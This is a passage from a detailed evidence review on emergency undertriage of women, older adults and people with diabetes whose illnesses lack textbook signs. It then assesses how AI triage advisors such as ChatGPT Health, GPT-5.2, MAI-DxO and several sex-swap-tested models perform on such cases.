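| Critically ill patients at levels 3 to 5, per 100 visits | 1.42 | 0.55 |
| Share of all patients at levels 3 to 5 who were critically ill | 3.2% | 0.8% |

Nurses recognised a slightly larger share of emergencies among the over-80s than among younger patients, mainly because they put more of all over-80s at level 1 or 2 (56%, against 33% of younger patients). But critical illness was more than three times as common among the over-80s, so nurses still missed more cases in that group. Among patients asked to wait, the older ones were about four times as likely to be critically ill.

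This largely resolves a disagreement between two of the big studies. Hinson and colleagues found that undertriage rose with age. Compared with patients under 30, those aged 70 and over had 1.5 times the odds of needing a more urgent level if nurses had put them at level 3, and 2.2 times the odds if nurses had put them at level 4 or 5. The last row of the table shows this comparison between patients who received the same level. Sax and colleagues found that patients aged 80 and over had a 34% lower risk of undertriage than adults under 30. But their definition of undertriage includes many minor errors, such as putting a patient who needed two kinds of tests at level 4. That error can happen more often with younger patients because nurses put them at level 4 more often.

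Some smaller studies give much worse figures. *Effect of age adjustment on two triage methods* cites one in which the ESI identified fewer than half of the older adults who needed a lifesaving procedure, although two others found the scale valid for this age group. Nguyen notes that the studies with poor results counted triage as correct only when the patient was assigned level 1, and that they had no younger patients for comparison. In Sax and colleagues' data, which allow a rough comparison, nurses gave 61% of the most critically ill adults of all ages a less urgent level than 1, usually level 2. Failing to assign level 1 is therefore a general weakness of ESI triage, and it isn't clear that the problem is worse in older patients.

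Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2014), in *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients*, used a stricter test. Two experts in Basel reviewed the triage notes of 519 patients aged 65 and over and assigned their own triage levels, without knowing the nurses' ratings or the patients' outcomes. They judged that nurses had undertriaged 22.5% of the patients and overtriaged 2.9%. This method can detect misapplied triage rules even when no harm followed, but not a nurse's failure to ask a relevant question, because the experts saw only what the nurse had written down. The study also gives no figure for younger adults.

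Injuries can lack their textbook signs too, and an older person with a serious head injury can still talk normally. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* covers 4,922 injured patients aged 65 and over at a hospital in Kraków, Poland. Nurses put 34.4% of the severely injured ones in the less urgent levels, against a recommended limit of 5%. Among patients with head and neck injuries, those the nurses underrated had a median Glasgow Coma Scale score of 15 (fully alert), compared with 5 (deeply unconscious) for those rated correctly.

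*Retrospective Analysis of Atypical Chest Pain Presentations in Older Adults* (Somo, Okobi and colleagues, 2025) used a national US survey of emergency visits to test whether atypical symptoms lead to missed acute coronary syndrome in people aged 65 and over. It looks like the most direct study of older people with heart problems but no chest pain, but it provides very little evidence because only 15 of the 2,470 visits ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, seven of them without chest pain. The odds ratio for receiving the diagnosis with atypical symptoms was 0.90, with an interval from 0.32 to 2.49, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

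More data from this survey would not settle the matter, because it doesn't follow patients after the visit. A woman who went home with "weakness" and had a heart attack the next day is counted as not having acute coronary syndrome. Somo and colleagues also searched for the diagnosis using codes that US hospitals stopped using in October 2015, although their data run to 2018 or 2020 (the paper gives both dates). That may be why they found so few cases. Their result is not evidence that hospitals recognise these patients well.

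### People with diabetes

The evidence is thinnest for people with diabetes. Sax and colleagues found a 30% higher risk of undertriage among patients who took insulin or a sulfonylurea, a type of tablet that lowers blood sugar. The paper's details suggest a cause other than nurses missing silent heart attacks in these patients.

Insulin and sulfonylureas can both push blood sugar dangerously low, which is treated in an emergency with concentrated dextrose, a sugar solution. Sax and colleagues counted a visit triaged at level 3 as undertriaged if the patient later needed this treatment. This criterion accounted for 11,984 of the undertriaged visits, and more than half of those patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea. In the paper's unadjusted counts, excluding overtriaged visits, undertriage was about 25% more common among users of these drugs than among other patients, but the difference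 disappears when the dextrose cases are removed.

That calculation is rough because it leaves out the paper's adjustments for age, vital signs and other illnesses, but it suggests that nurses were mostly underrating low blood sugar. Low blood sugar is an emergency, and flagging these drugs at triage, as Sax and colleagues propose, might catch it sooner. But the 30% provides almost no information about heart attacks or infections, and it excludes people who control their diabetes with diet or other drugs.

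The Oman study comes closer. Almost half of its patients had diabetes, and those with atypical symptoms were more likely to have it. Atypical symptoms had a significant effect on the delay before treatment, but diabetes itself did not. This would be expected if staff react to the symptoms rather than to the diabetes diagnosis. However, only 69 of the 426 patients were treated on time, too few to rule out a modest effect of diabetes. Al-Rumhi and colleagues do not give triage levels for patients with and without diabetes. A study that compared these levels for confirmed heart attacks, separately for cases with and without chest pain, would fill the largest gap in this evidence.

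### Why staff underrate these patients

One proposed cause is that nurses and doctors judge how likely a diagnosis is by how closely the patient matches a typical case they remember. If they picture a heart attack patient as a man clutching his chest, a patient with nausea and weakness seems more likely to have a stomach upset. This error can affect ESI triage because the nurse's answer to the high-risk question depends on what the nurse already suspects.

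The results from Oman and the stroke figures fit this explanation well, but they show only that staff missed cases without the usual signs, not what staff were thinking. A finding from Porto Alegre complicates the explanation, because nurses there also underrated patients with chest pain, the best-known symptom of a heart attack. The odds of needing a higher level than the nurse had given were 1.4 to 1.9 times as high for these patients as for those with general complaints.

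Another proposed cause is premature closure, which means settling on a harmless explanation and no longer looking for others. Relias Media's *Common Misdiagnoses of Myocardial Infarction* lists what doctors diagnosed instead in the 19 patients whose heart attacks they missed in Pope and colleagues' study. About half (47%) had chest pain that their doctors attributed to a cause other than the heart, while 16% were diagnosed with a lung problem and 11% with stable angina. The woman in Georgia likewise went home after her doctors settled on a stomach problem despite her rising troponin.

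However, a final diagnosis doesn't show when a doctor stopped looking for other causes. A doctor who considers a heart attack but decides against it after seeing a normal ECG has reasoned sensibly but reached the wrong diagnosis. *Failure to Admit Chest Pain Patients with Acute Ischemia*, a commentary on the same study, puts more weight on skills that doctors could improve, such as reading ECGs and recognising that worsening angina is a reason to admit a patient.

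Nurses should check vital signs before they settle on triage level 3, but in the Basel study they recorded a full set for only 28 of 176 such patients. They usually left out the breathing rate, which takes a minute to count by hand. When they measured it, the odds that the triage level was correct were 4.5 times as high. The measurement may have changed the nurse's decision, or the nurses who took it may have been more careful in other ways.

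Grossmann and colleagues suspect that nurses sometimes knowingly choose a lower level because level 2 requires an immediate place in the treatment area and a crowded department has none. If so, part of the undertriage results from a lack of beds and has little to do with how nurses interpret symptoms. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem, since ten of the Basel nurses averaged 4.9 out of 6 on a triage test before any extra training.

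A third cause applies mostly to women. A racing heart, breathlessness and a tight chest occur in both panic attacks and heart attacks, and a doctor who expects anxiety in a woman may not look for another cause. In some experiments, doctors and medical students judging identical heart symptoms in written or filmed cases more readily chose a psychological explanation if the patient was a woman, particularly if she was middle-aged or mentioned recent stress. But the participants were making diagnoses, not assigning triage levels in a busy department, and it is unknown how much undertriage this habit causes.

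Communication problems are a plausible cause of undertriage in older patients. *The validity of the canadian triage and acuity scale* notes that these patients often can't explain their condition or history clearly. The missed strokes among patients with reduced consciousness in Cincinnati fit this explanation. In Basel, a vague complaint such as weakness had an odds ratio for undertriage of 1.66 compared with a specific one, but the interval ran from 0.77 to 3.60, so the result is compatible with no effect. The Kraków findings count against the explanation, because nurses there underrated patients who could speak well. An experiment could test it by showing nurses filmed patients who describe the same illness either clearly or confusedly, then comparing the ratings.

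### Whether the groups simply differ in risk

All these explanations assume that staff misjudge the patient. The rival view is that staff assess patients correctly, and that the groups differ in how likely they are to be seriously ill.

Suppose doctors order a brain scan whenever they think the chance of a stroke is above 1%. A dizzy 80-year-old would meet that threshold but a dizzy 30-year-old would not, because the base rate (how common a condition is in a group before symptoms are considered) is much lower at 30. Doctors who followed this rule perfectly would miss nearly all the strokes in dizzy 30-year-olds and very few in dizzy 80-year-olds. The stroke records have a similar pattern. Among stroke patients aged 18 to 44, 4.0% had earlier been sent home from an emergency department with a diagnosis of headache or dizziness, compared with only 0.6% of those aged 75 and over.

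The same reasoning could explain why doctors sent home more women under 55 with heart problems, since few women of that age have them. Whether that counts as an error depends on how many healthy people we are willing to test to find one more emergency. Differences in risk explain at most part of the Oman result. Nurses may rate indigestion as less urgent because it is rarely a heart attack, which could explain the 62%, but not the 38% of patients with textbook symptoms whom they also underrated.

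Case mix explains part of the age difference in triage accuracy, but the ESI does seem to sort older walk-in patients less well. Nguyen measured how often a critically ill patient had a more urgent level than a patient who was not critically ill, counting ties as half. The figure was 82% for younger adults and 75% for the over-80s. This gap might exist only because older people arrive with different complaints, or more often by ambulance. Comparing only patients who had arrived in the same way reduced it from 6.5 to 4.0 percentage points. The gap was 1.6 points among ambulance arrivals and 8.4 points among people who walked in. Comparing patients with the same type of complaint did not reduce the gap.

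Race offers the best test of the rival view that patients rated less urgent are in fact less ill, although it isn't one of the three groups considered here. *Non-White Patients Assigned Less Severe Triage Scores* reports that in US records, Hispanic patients with chest pain had an average triage level of 2.68, compared with 2.55 for White patients, where a higher number is less urgent. If the Hispanic patients had been less ill, doctors should have done less for them, but they did more (4.13 units against 3.55 on a standard billing measure of doctors' work). The extra work could also reflect poorer care before the visit, so the records can't settle the question.

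An experiment can fix each patient's true need in advance. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) describes four filmed triage cases with known correct levels, each played by a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor. Each of the 191 nurses saw only one version of a case. They undertriaged 18% of the cases with White actors, 22% of those with Black actors and 24% of those with Hispanic actors. The adjusted odds ratio for undertriage, compared with White actors, was 1.68 for Hispanic actors (interval 1.002 to 2.82) and 1.53 for Black actors, but the interval for Black actors included 1.

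The Hispanic result is barely statistically significant, and a simpler comparison of the three percentages was not significant. Only 24% of the invited nurses responded, and with only four cases, one actor's performance could shift the outcome. The experiment is still the best evidence here that nurses sometimes rate the same illness differently in different people. It was not designed to compare men with women or older patients with younger ones, and it did not cover diabetes. For those groups, the evidence on the triage levels humans assign comes almost entirely from records, in which illness varies along with the patient's group.

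### Why the true number of missed cases is higher

Researchers can count a missed emergency only if somebody later recognises it. Suppose 100 people with heart attacks come to a hospital, and doctors admit 90 and send 10 home. Three of the ten return and get the right diagnosis. The others recover without knowing what they had, die at home or go to a hospital whose records the researchers don't have. The records contain 93 heart attacks, three of them missed at first, so the miss rate appears to be 3.2% when it was 10%.

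Each kind of study misses different cases. The nine-state stroke records leave out anyone who died after going home or had the stroke more than 30 days later. The Oman study includes only people who eventually had the procedure, and the Boston study could not count patients who went home and died there. Sax and colleagues' method overlooks undertriage when the hospital misses the diagnosis. Guerra-Adames and colleagues note that there is no accepted standard for deciding whether a patient was undertriaged, and that outcomes can't reflect everything the nurse knew at the time.

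Undercounting can also hide or reverse a difference between groups. Suppose doctors send home 15 of 100 women with heart attacks and 10 of 100 men. The women's symptoms are vaguer, so only three of the 15 later get the right diagnosis, compared with four of the ten men. Among recorded heart attacks, the miss rate is then 3.4% for women and 4.3% for men, although doctors missed 50% more women than men. The same could happen with older people whose families attribute their deaths to age, or with people with diabetes whose heart attacks cause few symptoms. Patients without textbook signs are the most likely to be missing from the data, because a second doctor may miss the diagnosis for the same reason as the first.

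## How AI advisors do when textbook signs are missing

The main tests that bear on how presentation affects AI advice use stand-ins for atypical cases, such as emergencies that have not yet become obvious or medical histories with facts removed. They do not compare cases of one disease with and without its textbook signs, so it takes care to work out what the results imply for a patient whose heart attack causes no chest pain.

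### GPT-4 on cases that doctors first got wrong

*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) is the oldest of the tests and the one most directly about atypical presentations. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 25 cases from a Japanese journal for general doctors. All were based on real patients with unusual presentations of common diseases that a doctor had at first misdiagnosed. Two physicians sorted the cases into four categories, from nearly typical to highly atypical, by how far they lacked the disease's usual features. GPT-4 received the history, examination findings and laboratory results, and had to list possible diagnoses in order of likelihood.

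GPT-4's first five diagnoses included the right one in four of the six nearly typical cases (67%) but only one of the six highly atypical cases (17%). In the two categories in between, the rates were four of nine (44%) and one of four (25%).

The groups are so small that one case can change the result. The paper's case-by-case list shows five successes among the nearly typical cases rather than four, which would make their rate 83%, and only the count of five fits the paper's overall total of 11 successes in 25. Shikino and colleagues report a barely significant difference between the less and the more atypical cases (P = 0.048). With a count of four, the same kind of test gives a P value of about 0.10, which is not significant.

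The categories also contained different diseases. The nearly typical cases included asthma and a reaction to too much caffeine, while the highly atypical ones included leukaemia, rectal cancer and a tear in the body's main artery (aortic dissection). GPT-4 may have done worse on the highly atypical cases because those diseases are harder to identify from a written case, even with textbook signs. The set has no textbook cases of the same diseases for comparison.

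The one heart attack was in a 55-year-old woman, in the second-least atypical category, and GPT-4 ranked it second. That would probably be good enough for triage, since an advisor that ranks a heart attack second should send the patient to hospital. GPT-4 left the aortic dissection, which can kill within hours, out of its top five diagnoses. But Shikino and colleagues asked only for diagnoses, not for how urgently the patient should act, and GPT-4 is several generations old. The study is a reason to suspect a problem, but its rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

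### ChatGPT Health and emergencies that are still developing

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which Mount Sinai publicised, did assess advice on urgency. The researchers ran the test in January 2026, within days of the tool's launch. According to the study's log, ChatGPT Health was then using GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The 60 vignettes were 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. The researchers prompted the tool to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

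The emergency department was the single correct answer in only two of the 30 scenarios. One was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The other was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who was very thirsty, urinating often and slightly nauseated. This patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health undertriaged these two patients in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

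A peer reviewer objected that four emergency vignettes were too few to support the paper's main claim. The team then added four textbook emergencies: a stroke with weakness on one side, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and an aortic dissection with sudden tearing chest pain. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses.

The responses were not independent. If they had been, chance could hardly explain a gap between 0 of 128 and 33 of 64. The 16 prompts for each vignette differed only in details such as race, sex (which made no significant difference) or a remark that played the symptoms down. As the same reviewer pointed out, 960 responses don't amount to 960 separate tests if most of the variations don't affect the model's answers. The comparison is closer to one between two conditions and four others, and asthma alone accounted for 28 of the 33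 errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran the textbook cases more than two weeks after the others, and acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

The two missed emergencies were not atypical in the sense used here either. The patients had textbook signs of their conditions, wheezing for asthma and thirst and frequent urination for uncontrolled diabetes. They lacked the signs of a *severe* case, such as being too breathless to speak. ChatGPT Health often named the condition correctly but still advised waiting. In one response it described the diabetic patient's results as most consistent with "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis", which is an emergency even when mild. A painless heart attack poses a different problem, because the advisor must first suspect the heart.

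ChatGPT Health's explanations contain a reasoning error that could also affect atypical cases. In several asthma responses, it cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason for less urgency, although test results in the same message pointed to approaching respiratory failure. An advisor that treats the absence of one danger sign as evidence of safety might do the same when chest pain is absent. In the ketoacidosis scenario, adding test results seems to have made triage worse. The tool undertriaged the patient in 5 of 16 responses when the message included blood results, but in none of 16 when it gave only symptoms. Some of the five undertriaged responses cited normal potassium or stable vital signs as reassuring.

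The study's supplement lists the 39 scenarios that Ramaswamy and colleagues used, including the four textbook emergencies and five extra scenarios about suicidal thoughts. None is a heart attack without chest pain. The closest scenario is new chest pain on exertion, for which the correct answer was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The meningitis patient had the classic headache, fever and stiff neck.

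A few scenarios had vague symptoms. In one, a new blood pressure drug had lowered the patient's sodium level, causing only nausea and lightheadedness. In another, a patient with kidney disease had leg cramps caused by too much potassium, which can stop the heart. The physicians accepted either of the two most urgent levels for these patients. Across the 12 scenarios where they accepted both, ChatGPT Health gave a less urgent answer in only 2 of 384 responses. That is encouraging, but the scoring counted "within 24 to 48 hours" as correct, so it could not detect a harmful delay of a day or two.

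On the 30 vignettes with a single correct triage level, the tool recommended too much care in 25% of responses and too little in 9%. When patients who could safely have stayed at home reported only symptoms, it recommended too much care 95% of the time. A general reluctance to send people to hospital is therefore unlikely to explain its failure on asthma.

### How much depends on the form of the answer

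OpenAI said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to the medical news site Pulse Today. The prompt asked for a one-letter answer, which people rarely request from a chatbot. It also told the tool to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask questions first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested whether such instructions matter. They ran the 60 vignettes on six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region.

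The study used either the original prompt or a rewrite that gave the same facts in a patient's words, and asked for either a one-letter answer or ordinary prose. A physician checked the rewrites, and two language models acting as judges converted each prose answer into one of the four levels.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged | Correct level, all 60 vignettes |
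|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% | 82% |
| Original | Prose | 35% | 81% |
| Patient's words | Prose | 50% | 79% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 21% | 84% |

The undertriage column covers the same four vignettes as the original 52%, but only one of the 16 variations of each. ChatGPT Health had undertriaged one of those four versions, so it is fairest to compare the column's rates with 25%, although a rate based on four answers is extremely imprecise.

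Overall accuracy barely changed between formats, while measured undertriage tripled. The judges had rated every prose answer that counted as undertriage "within 24 to 48 hours", though many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The four-level scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so a judge has to choose one of the two for such advice. In one set of six answers to the ketoacidosis case, one judge counted one answer as sending the patient to the emergency department, and the other counted five.

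Requiring a model to answer with a letter instead of prose can also make it look worse. In a separate experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times in each format on five models. When answering with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care, GPT-5.2 chose it four times and Gemini 3 Flash six times. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in prose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

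These results are good evidence that the 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots undertriage emergencies, but they don't show that the failures are only a matter of scoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that each format produced a new answer, so the models may really have given less urgent advice in prose. In one case, the failures also persisted in every format. When the original asthma patient reported only symptoms, the six models chose the emergency department in at most a third of their answers. However, the physician who audited a sample of the answers did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for that patient. From a single case, we can't tell whether the models share a weakness or the official answer is too strict.

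Each scenario had two versions, one with measurements or test results and one with symptoms alone. Comparing them is more relevant to atypical presentations than the dispute over the headline rate. When the models answered the patient-style messages in prose, they chose a correct triage level for 85% of the vignettes with measurements or test results and 73% of those with symptoms alone. All six models did worse with symptoms alone. Counting both judges' decisions, there were 103 undertriage errors on the symptom-only vignettes and 34 on the others. ChatGPT Health had also been less accurate without test results, but mostly because it overtriaged more.

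Some of that gap comes from how the vignettes were built. Ramaswamy's team kept the same correct answer when they removed the measurements, even where the remaining symptoms were less alarming. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that a person with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a blood sugar reading. A person with a possible heart attack would not normally have a troponin result, so the symptom-only version is the realistic one in that case.

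About 60% of the prose answers were conditional, telling the patient to go to the emergency department if some reading was high or some symptom returned. Fraile Navarro and colleagues defend this as a reasonable first step in a conversation, and for worsening asthma it may well be. It is less safe for patients with atypical presentations, because a conditional plan works only if the patient will have the sign it names. Advice such as "go to hospital if you develop chest pain" keeps a woman with nausea and weakness at home if her heart attack never causes chest pain. The study did not test this risk, because its vignettes include no such patient and each exchange ended after one answer.

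### Headaches with facts left out

Leaving facts out of a patient's history can also make an emergency hard to recognise. Auger and Scott (2026) did this systematically for headaches in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*. They simulated 1,000 consultations covering 33 causes of head or face pain, from migraine to bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage). For each patient, they fixed the diagnosis and the features required by the international diagnostic criteria, then filled in the other details at random. A scripted doctor asked the questions, and a small language model turned the fixed facts into answers in the voice of a particular kind of patient, such as a rambling or guarded one.

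The complete script covered 40 features, but in some transcripts the doctor asked about only 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of them. Auger and Scott had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini read each transcript and recommend immediate care, care within 48 hours, a routine appointment within one to six months, or self-management. They classified a routine appointment or self-management as unsafe if the patient had one of seven conditions that threaten life or sight.

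GPT-5.2's advice was unsafe in 7.0% of these emergencies (3 of 43) when it had the full history and in 42.9% (18 of 42) when it had a fifth of the history. These counts are small, but the confidence intervals don't overlap. For GPT-5-mini, the rate rose from 9.3% to 54.8%. The errors are also more serious than those in the ChatGPT Health test, which counted advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours as undertriage. Auger and Scott counted that advice as safe, so patients who followed the advice they counted as unsafe would have waited at least a month or received no appointment.

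The models became only slightly more cautious in other ways when they had less information. GPT-5.2 listed an average of 5.3 possible diagnoses whether it had a fifth of the history or all of it. When asked whether to order a scan or a lumbar puncture, it could answer that it had too little information to decide. It did so in only 13.8% of decisions with the shortest histories, compared with 5.2% with complete ones, although a doctor with so few facts would normally ask more questions.

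Whether the models listed the correct diagnosis depended heavily on the condition. With full histories, GPT-5.2 listed it 97.5% of the time. Even with the shortest histories, both models always listed migraine and tension headache when those were correct. This is weak evidence of diagnostic skill, because a model that listed migraine for almost every headache would do about as well on the migraine cases. When the correct diagnosis was subarachnoid haemorrhage or meningitis, each model listed it for at most half of the shortest histories.

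A textbook sign may be missing from a history because nobody asked about it or because the patient doesn't have it. A sudden, extremely severe headache is the textbook sign of subarachnoid haemorrhage. If the doctor never asks how the pain began, the patient may well have that sign, and one more question would reveal it. A patient with an atypical haemorrhage would answer that the pain came on gradually, which would wrongly count against the diagnosis. Auger and Scott's results can't show how the models would handle such an answer, because every patient in the study met the diagnostic criteria. A misleading answer could easily be harder for them than a gap in the history.

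The test may also have made the emergencies look milder than they were, because every transcript ended by stating that the patient's neurological examination was normal. In the shortest transcripts, this was a large part of the information the models had. The unsafe rates cover only emergencies, so they don't show how many people with migraine the models would have sent to hospital. Sending everyone to hospital on the basis of eight facts about a headache would be safe for the few with a haemorrhage but would overtriage nearly everyone else.

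### The difference between women and men in the headache study

Auger and Scott report that, across all levels of completeness, GPT-5.2's triage was unsafe for 23.5% of women and 7.3% of men with emergencies. They give an odds ratio of 3.2, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 7.1, but do not describe how they calculated it.

The percentages fit 19 of 81 women and 4 of 55 men, and those counts also reproduce the paper's P value of 0.025. They give an odds ratio of about 3.9. Dividing one percentage by the other gives 3.2, so the published figure appears to be a mislabeled ratio of rates. If anything, the mistake makes the difference look slightly smaller. But the published interval is too narrow for such small counts. The usual formulas give an interval of about 1.2 to 9 for the ratio of rates and about 1.2 to 12 for the odds ratio.

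A larger problem is that Auger and Scott did not match the women's cases with the men's. The simulation generated every patient separately, so the women may by chance have had harder diagnoses, vaguer symptoms or shorter transcripts. GPT-5-mini's results were also worse for women (28.4% unsafe) than for men (14.5%), but this is weak support because both models read the same transcripts and would both have done worse on the women's cases if those happened to be harder.

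The comparison also seems to leave out many patients. There were 43 emergencies among the complete transcripts and 42 among the shortest, so all five levels together should contain about 210, but the counts for women and men add up to only 136. This is probably because some incomplete transcripts omitted the patient's sex, just as some omitted age. We therefore can't tell from this study whether GPT-5.2 gave worse advice because the patient was a woman, because of what the women's transcripts contained, or by chance. Testing pairs of transcripts that differ only in the patient's sex would separate the first explanation from the other two.

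### When the AI can ask questions and order tests

None of the tests so far let the model ask for more information or gave the same cases to doctors or nurses for comparison. A series of studies from Microsoft does both. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI system decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals findings only on request.

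Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, describes their jobs. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses up to three tests per round, a third watches the costs, and a fourth checks the reasoning for contradictions. The fifth, called Dr. Challenger, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis to prevent premature closure, which may also cause human doctors to miss heart attacks.

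In October 2026 the team published new results in *Science*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On a second set of more ordinary emergency department cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best of the models Microsoft tried in the system, and that better underlying models accounted for much of the improvement. It also notes that specialists, who would normally handle such difficult cases, did not take part.

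These large margins count against any general claim that AI can't cope with patients who don't fit a simple pattern. In one case DoNews describes, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

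But a case can be difficult without being atypical. Bleeding gums and loose teeth are textbook signs of scurvy, and the diagnosis is hard mainly because few doctors see the disease. Combining scattered clues to identify a rare disease takes broad knowledge, which language models have. The difficulty with a painless heart attack, by contrast, is deciding to look for something dangerous when nausea and weakness have many likelier explanations.

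The emergency department cases are closer to that situation. They come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of US emergency visits, so they should include many common diseases. But the correct answer for each case is presumably the hospital's own diagnosis. If the hospital missed a heart attack, a system that suspected one would be scored lower for it. The published accuracy figures also combine all patients, so they can't show whether MAI-DxO does equally well for women and men or for patients of different ages, or whether its accuracy falls when textbook signs are missing. They measure whether it found the diagnosis, not how urgently it would have told the patient to act.

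An AI advisor's ability to order tests matters a great deal for painless heart attacks. In a hospital, a system like MAI-DxO could request an ECG and a troponin test as soon as it considered a heart problem, but a chatbot advising someone at home can only tell them to go somewhere that offers those tests.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans to follow it with a hospital study in which, according to DoNews, real patients will talk to the system directly. That will be a harder test for the groups most at risk, because the simulation used a program with the case files that could answer any question about the patient, and confused older patients often can't do that.

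## Whether stating a patient's sex, age or diabetes changes the AI's advice

An AI advisor can also fail patients with clear symptoms if it treats those symptoms as less urgent in one group than in another. Researchers test for this by changing only the description of the patient. They have often tested sex this way, but hardly ever old age and apparently never diabetes.

### Counterfactual pairs and flip rates

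In a counterfactual pair, one copy of a case might describe a 58-year-old woman with chest pressure, a heart rate of 96 and three regular medicines, and the other a 58-year-old man with the same details. The model rates each copy separately. Because every case appears once as a woman's and once as a man's, the women can't have harder cases by chance, as they may have had in Auger and Scott's headache study.

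The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two copies get different triage levels. Suppose a model flips on 100 of 1,000 pairs, giving the less urgent level to the woman in 60 and to the man in 40. Its flip rate is 10%, and the ratio of flips against women to flips against men is 1.5. The net disadvantage to women is 20 flips per 1,000 pairs.

A model can have a high flip rate without favouring either sex, if the flips split evenly between them. Some flips may have nothing to do with sex, because many models give different answers to the same text, even on settings meant to prevent it. Researchers can measure this instability by sending the model the same version of a case twice. A flip also doesn't show which answer was right, since the urgency level given to the woman may be correct and the man's too high.

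### Emergency triage with the sex swapped

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on cases from the records of a Boston emergency department. The researchers drew 9,368 cases and copied 9,346 of them with the patient's sex switched. The other 22 involved complaints that only one sex can have, such as prostate problems. Each case gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, history and medicines. The records contain no names, so the researchers gave each patient a first name that suited their sex and race, and changed the name when they switched the sex.

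The models had to assign an ESI level and briefly justify it. Young and Matthews sampled evenly across triage levels and types of complaint, so the results aren't the rates a real department would see. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the flip rate and the ratio.

| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women for each flip against men (95% confidence interval) | Woman rated less urgent, per 100 pairs | Man rated less urgent, per 100 pairs |
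|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | 21.0 | 22.8 |

The net differences between women and men were small. DeepSeek-V3.1 undertriaged women more often than men, by about four pairs per 100, and Gemini 3 Flash did so by fewer than two. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super undertriaged men more often, by a margin about as large as Gemini's. The other two models were close to even.

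Young and Matthews decided in advance to treat a flip rate above 5% as more than random variation, and all five models exceeded it. But that threshold was too low for some of the models. To test a remedy, the researchers removed the name, age and sex from both copies, which should have left two identical texts. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave different levels in 11.9% of pairs, Mistral Small 3.2 in 13.5% and Nemotron in 63.5%. The flip rates of these three models may therefore reflect little besides random variation. Gemini 3 Flash flipped on only 0.5% of the identical texts, and on 2 of 499 in a separate repeat test, so nearly all of its 11.7% flip rate probably comes from the changed name and sex.

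Instability doesn't explain the direction of the flips, though. Random changes should go against women and men equally often, and DeepSeek's did when the name, age and sex were removed (a ratio of 1.00). With those details present, they went against women twice as often as against men. The ratios are therefore better evidence than the flip rates that the stated group affects the advice.

Both models that put women at a disadvantage did so most strongly for chest pain. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent in 91 chest pain pairs and the man less urgent in 10, a ratio of 9.1. Because it rated the man less urgent in so few pairs, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 17, but chance can't explain the difference. If chest pain made up an eighth of all pairs, as planned, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8% of chest pain pairs. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.8.

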